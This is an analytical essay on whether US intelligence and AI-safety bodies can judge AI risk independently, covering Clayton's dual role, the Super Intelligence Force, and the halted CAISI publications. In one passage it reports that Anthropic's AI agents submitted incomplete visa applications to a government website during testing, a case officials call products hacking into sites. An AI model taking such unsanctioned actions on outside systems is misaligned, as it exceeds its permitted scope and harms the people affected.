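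They have a recent reason to be cautious. In May 2025 Clayton's predecessor, Tulsi Gabbard, removed the acting head of the National Intelligence Council and his deputy, shortly after the council produced an assessment that undercut the administration's case for deporting alleged Venezuelan gang members. Her office said she was ending politicisation. Under Gabbard, ODNI had also set up a group to investigate "weaponization" and root out politicisation across the intelligence agencies. Officials on both sides of the dispute appealed to the norm of neutrality, so those appeals alone are not evidence of who is following it.

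The United States has faced a similar problem. In 1987 Secretary of State George Shultz told the congressional inquiry into the Iran–Contra affair that he had come to doubt the objectivity of some intelligence because the people who supplied it were also involved in policy. William Casey, the CIA director during the affair, sat in President Reagan's cabinet. His successor, William Webster, stayed out of the cabinet to keep more distance from policy.

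Butler's review suggests another standard by recommending that the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee be "demonstrably beyond influence, and thus probably in his last post". Clayton could hardly meet that standard while running a White House task force, whatever his integrity.

The two jobs also make his statements harder to interpret. If he says in a speech that China will not slow down, listeners cannot tell whether he is reporting an agreed intelligence judgement or making the administration's case. Companies may also be unsure which other agencies will receive what they report, because an AI developer that tells the Super Intelligence Force about a security failure is also telling the head of the intelligence community.

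Most of the benefits of Clayton's access could be kept if somebody else led the task force, since he could still brief it as intelligence director. There is no public evidence that he has changed an assessment, but the risk that he could is enough to justify some protection. For example, the National Intelligence Council could be allowed to publish its AI judgements without his approval, including likelihoods and any disagreement between agencies.

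### What the Super Intelligence Force has done

Trump announced the force without saying what powers it would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out. Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Hindustan Times also lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, with David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

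According to press reports on the charter, the force will study risks to banks, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services, as well as biological threats. It will also consider whether the law should require AI developers to report break-ins, hacking by their models and attempts to bypass safeguards. Its final report is to cover civil liberties and the possible harm from too much regulation.

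The force adopted the charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this started the 120-day period, which would end on 12 February 2027. Some earlier reports implied that the period began with Trump's announcement, which would make the deadline 1 February.

At the same meeting, the members agreed to commission the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study AI risk. The study will cover cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last subject brings in loss of control, which the published intelligence assessments have barely covered. Sacks co-chairs the council, so he is connected with both the study and the body that ordered it.

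The leaders had already warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael will build a system for companies to report breaches and other problems early. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, will lead a group working on the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September. A White House account of the October meeting indicated that the members did not discuss new laws or rules.

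The force's first test was a case involving Anthropic, whose AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August 2026. Clayton said on 17 October that the government had immediately told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent it from happening again. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he used the case to explain why the force was considering compulsory incident reports.

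Clayton opposes a pause and wants to avoid slowing developers down, but he also said that companies are responsible when their products hack into websites. "The American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat," he said. Calling him an opponent of regulation is therefore too simple. But policing requires laws to enforce, and in October Gold described the force as concentrating on existing ones.

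Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or only good publicity.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. The task force includes the FBI and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes its founding memorandum, which assigns it to advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation". The FBI, an intelligence agency as well as a police force, therefore belongs to another body with a stated preference about AI policy.

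By early December, the clearest results were promises from companies. Members of the Super Intelligence Force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December. According to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have board committees review their compliance by then.

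At that meeting, the officials and the companies repeated the reassuring assessment of cryptography that the NSA and its partners had issued the day before. The assessment may well be correct, but a policy task force was repeating it jointly with companies that had a commercial interest in calming the public, which is a mild form of the problem Butler described.

A clearer test will come in early 2027. In recent years ODNI has released the Annual Threat Assessment in March. If it does so again, Clayton will give the president his recommendations on AI policy and then, a few weeks later, present what should be a neutral assessment of AI threats.

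### The reported halt to CAISI's publications

CAISI is not an intelligence agency, so Directive 203 does not protect its independence. But its public reports let outsiders check official claims about AI. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government implemented Trump's testing order of 2 June (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, available from Hindustan Times). CAISI continued its internal evaluations.

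The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who also said the White House had made CAISI take down its May announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and xAI. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing, and were annoyed because they thought the order duplicated CAISI's work. OpenAI had spoken to the administration in support of CAISI.

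On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Writing as an individual senator rather than for a committee, he asked them to let CAISI continue its work and publish its research "to the extent possible". The letter, released by Senator Budd's office (2026), supports the administration's security aims and praises the NSA. Budd argued that CAISI's reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He cited only the Wall Street Journal for the halt, so the letter does not independently confirm it.

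Neither Cairncross nor Kratsios appears to have replied publicly. A White House spokeswoman had told the Wall Street Journal that the administration was "working closely together" and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. Her statement did not confirm or deny the instruction.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News in November, stated that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House answered the news agency's specific questions with a general statement about the Super Intelligence Force.

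A complete halt is hard to reconcile with the joint British and American assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which appeared in July, and the advice on containing AI agents that CAISI helped to publish in October. Officials may have made an exception for a Chinese model tested with an ally, and the October document gave advice rather than test results. The most likely explanation is that CAISI stopped publishing most of its evaluations, especially of American models, while some other work continued.

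The original justification has also weakened. Officials reportedly asked for a pause while they implemented the June order, but the White House said on 3 August that its voluntary tests were ready. Three months later, the centre was still not publishing. Officials may still have security reasons for withholding some results, such as details that would help an attacker choose a model. Those reasons would better justify removing passages, as the British institute does, than withholding every report.

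ABC News reports fears that a closer connection between the centre and the White House could lead officials to change or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others think it could bring the centre more attention and money. Its budget of $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre also had no permanent leader. The White House had removed one director in April within days of his appointment, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

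### What silence shows, and what former officials have said

When an agency does not call for AI regulation, readers can infer very little about what its staff think. Suppose an agency that privately favours regulation would stay silent 95 per cent of the time, and one that opposes it 99 per cent of the time. A reader who initially saw a 50 per cent chance that the agency favours regulation would lower that only to about 49 per cent after hearing nothing.

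Silence about a threat, such as the agencies' near-silence on loss of control, is more informative, because describing threats is their job.

The rules also restrict officials who disagree with government policy more than those who agree with it. Clayton could go on television to argue against a pause because the president agreed with him. A serving official who favoured a pause would have had to clear prepared testimony with the White House or risk dismissal. Under any administration, the public will therefore hear more support for government policy than exists inside the agencies.

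Former officials can correct some of that bias. Several disagreed with the position their agencies had taken on encryption. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2016 that he disagreed with Comey and thought end-to-end encryption was good for America. Hannigan, who had criticised technology companies while running GCHQ, said after leaving in 2017 that encryption was overwhelmingly a good thing and that he did not favour laws to weaken it.

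Former officials disagree about AI too. Jason Matheny, who once ran the American intelligence community's research agency, told senators in April 2023 that the country needed a licensing system for powerful models, but that a verifiable international pause would be close to impossible. In October 2025 Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Both had read secret intelligence for years, though neither had led an intelligence agency.

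After leaving his post as Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks backed the idea of a slowdown, according to KUNR, but told the heads of AI companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He supported voluntary restraint by companies, which does not require regulation.

Former officials may also have new interests. Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, a few months after stepping down as NSA director. He brought expertise in security, but he is no longer neutral on how the government should treat OpenAI. Others left office before the current models existed, so their opinions do not show what today's classified assessments contain.

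People with the most recent knowledge are often less free than others to speak under their own names. The two former officials who described the new arrangement at CAISI asked the Associated Press for anonymity because they feared repercussions for staff who still worked there.
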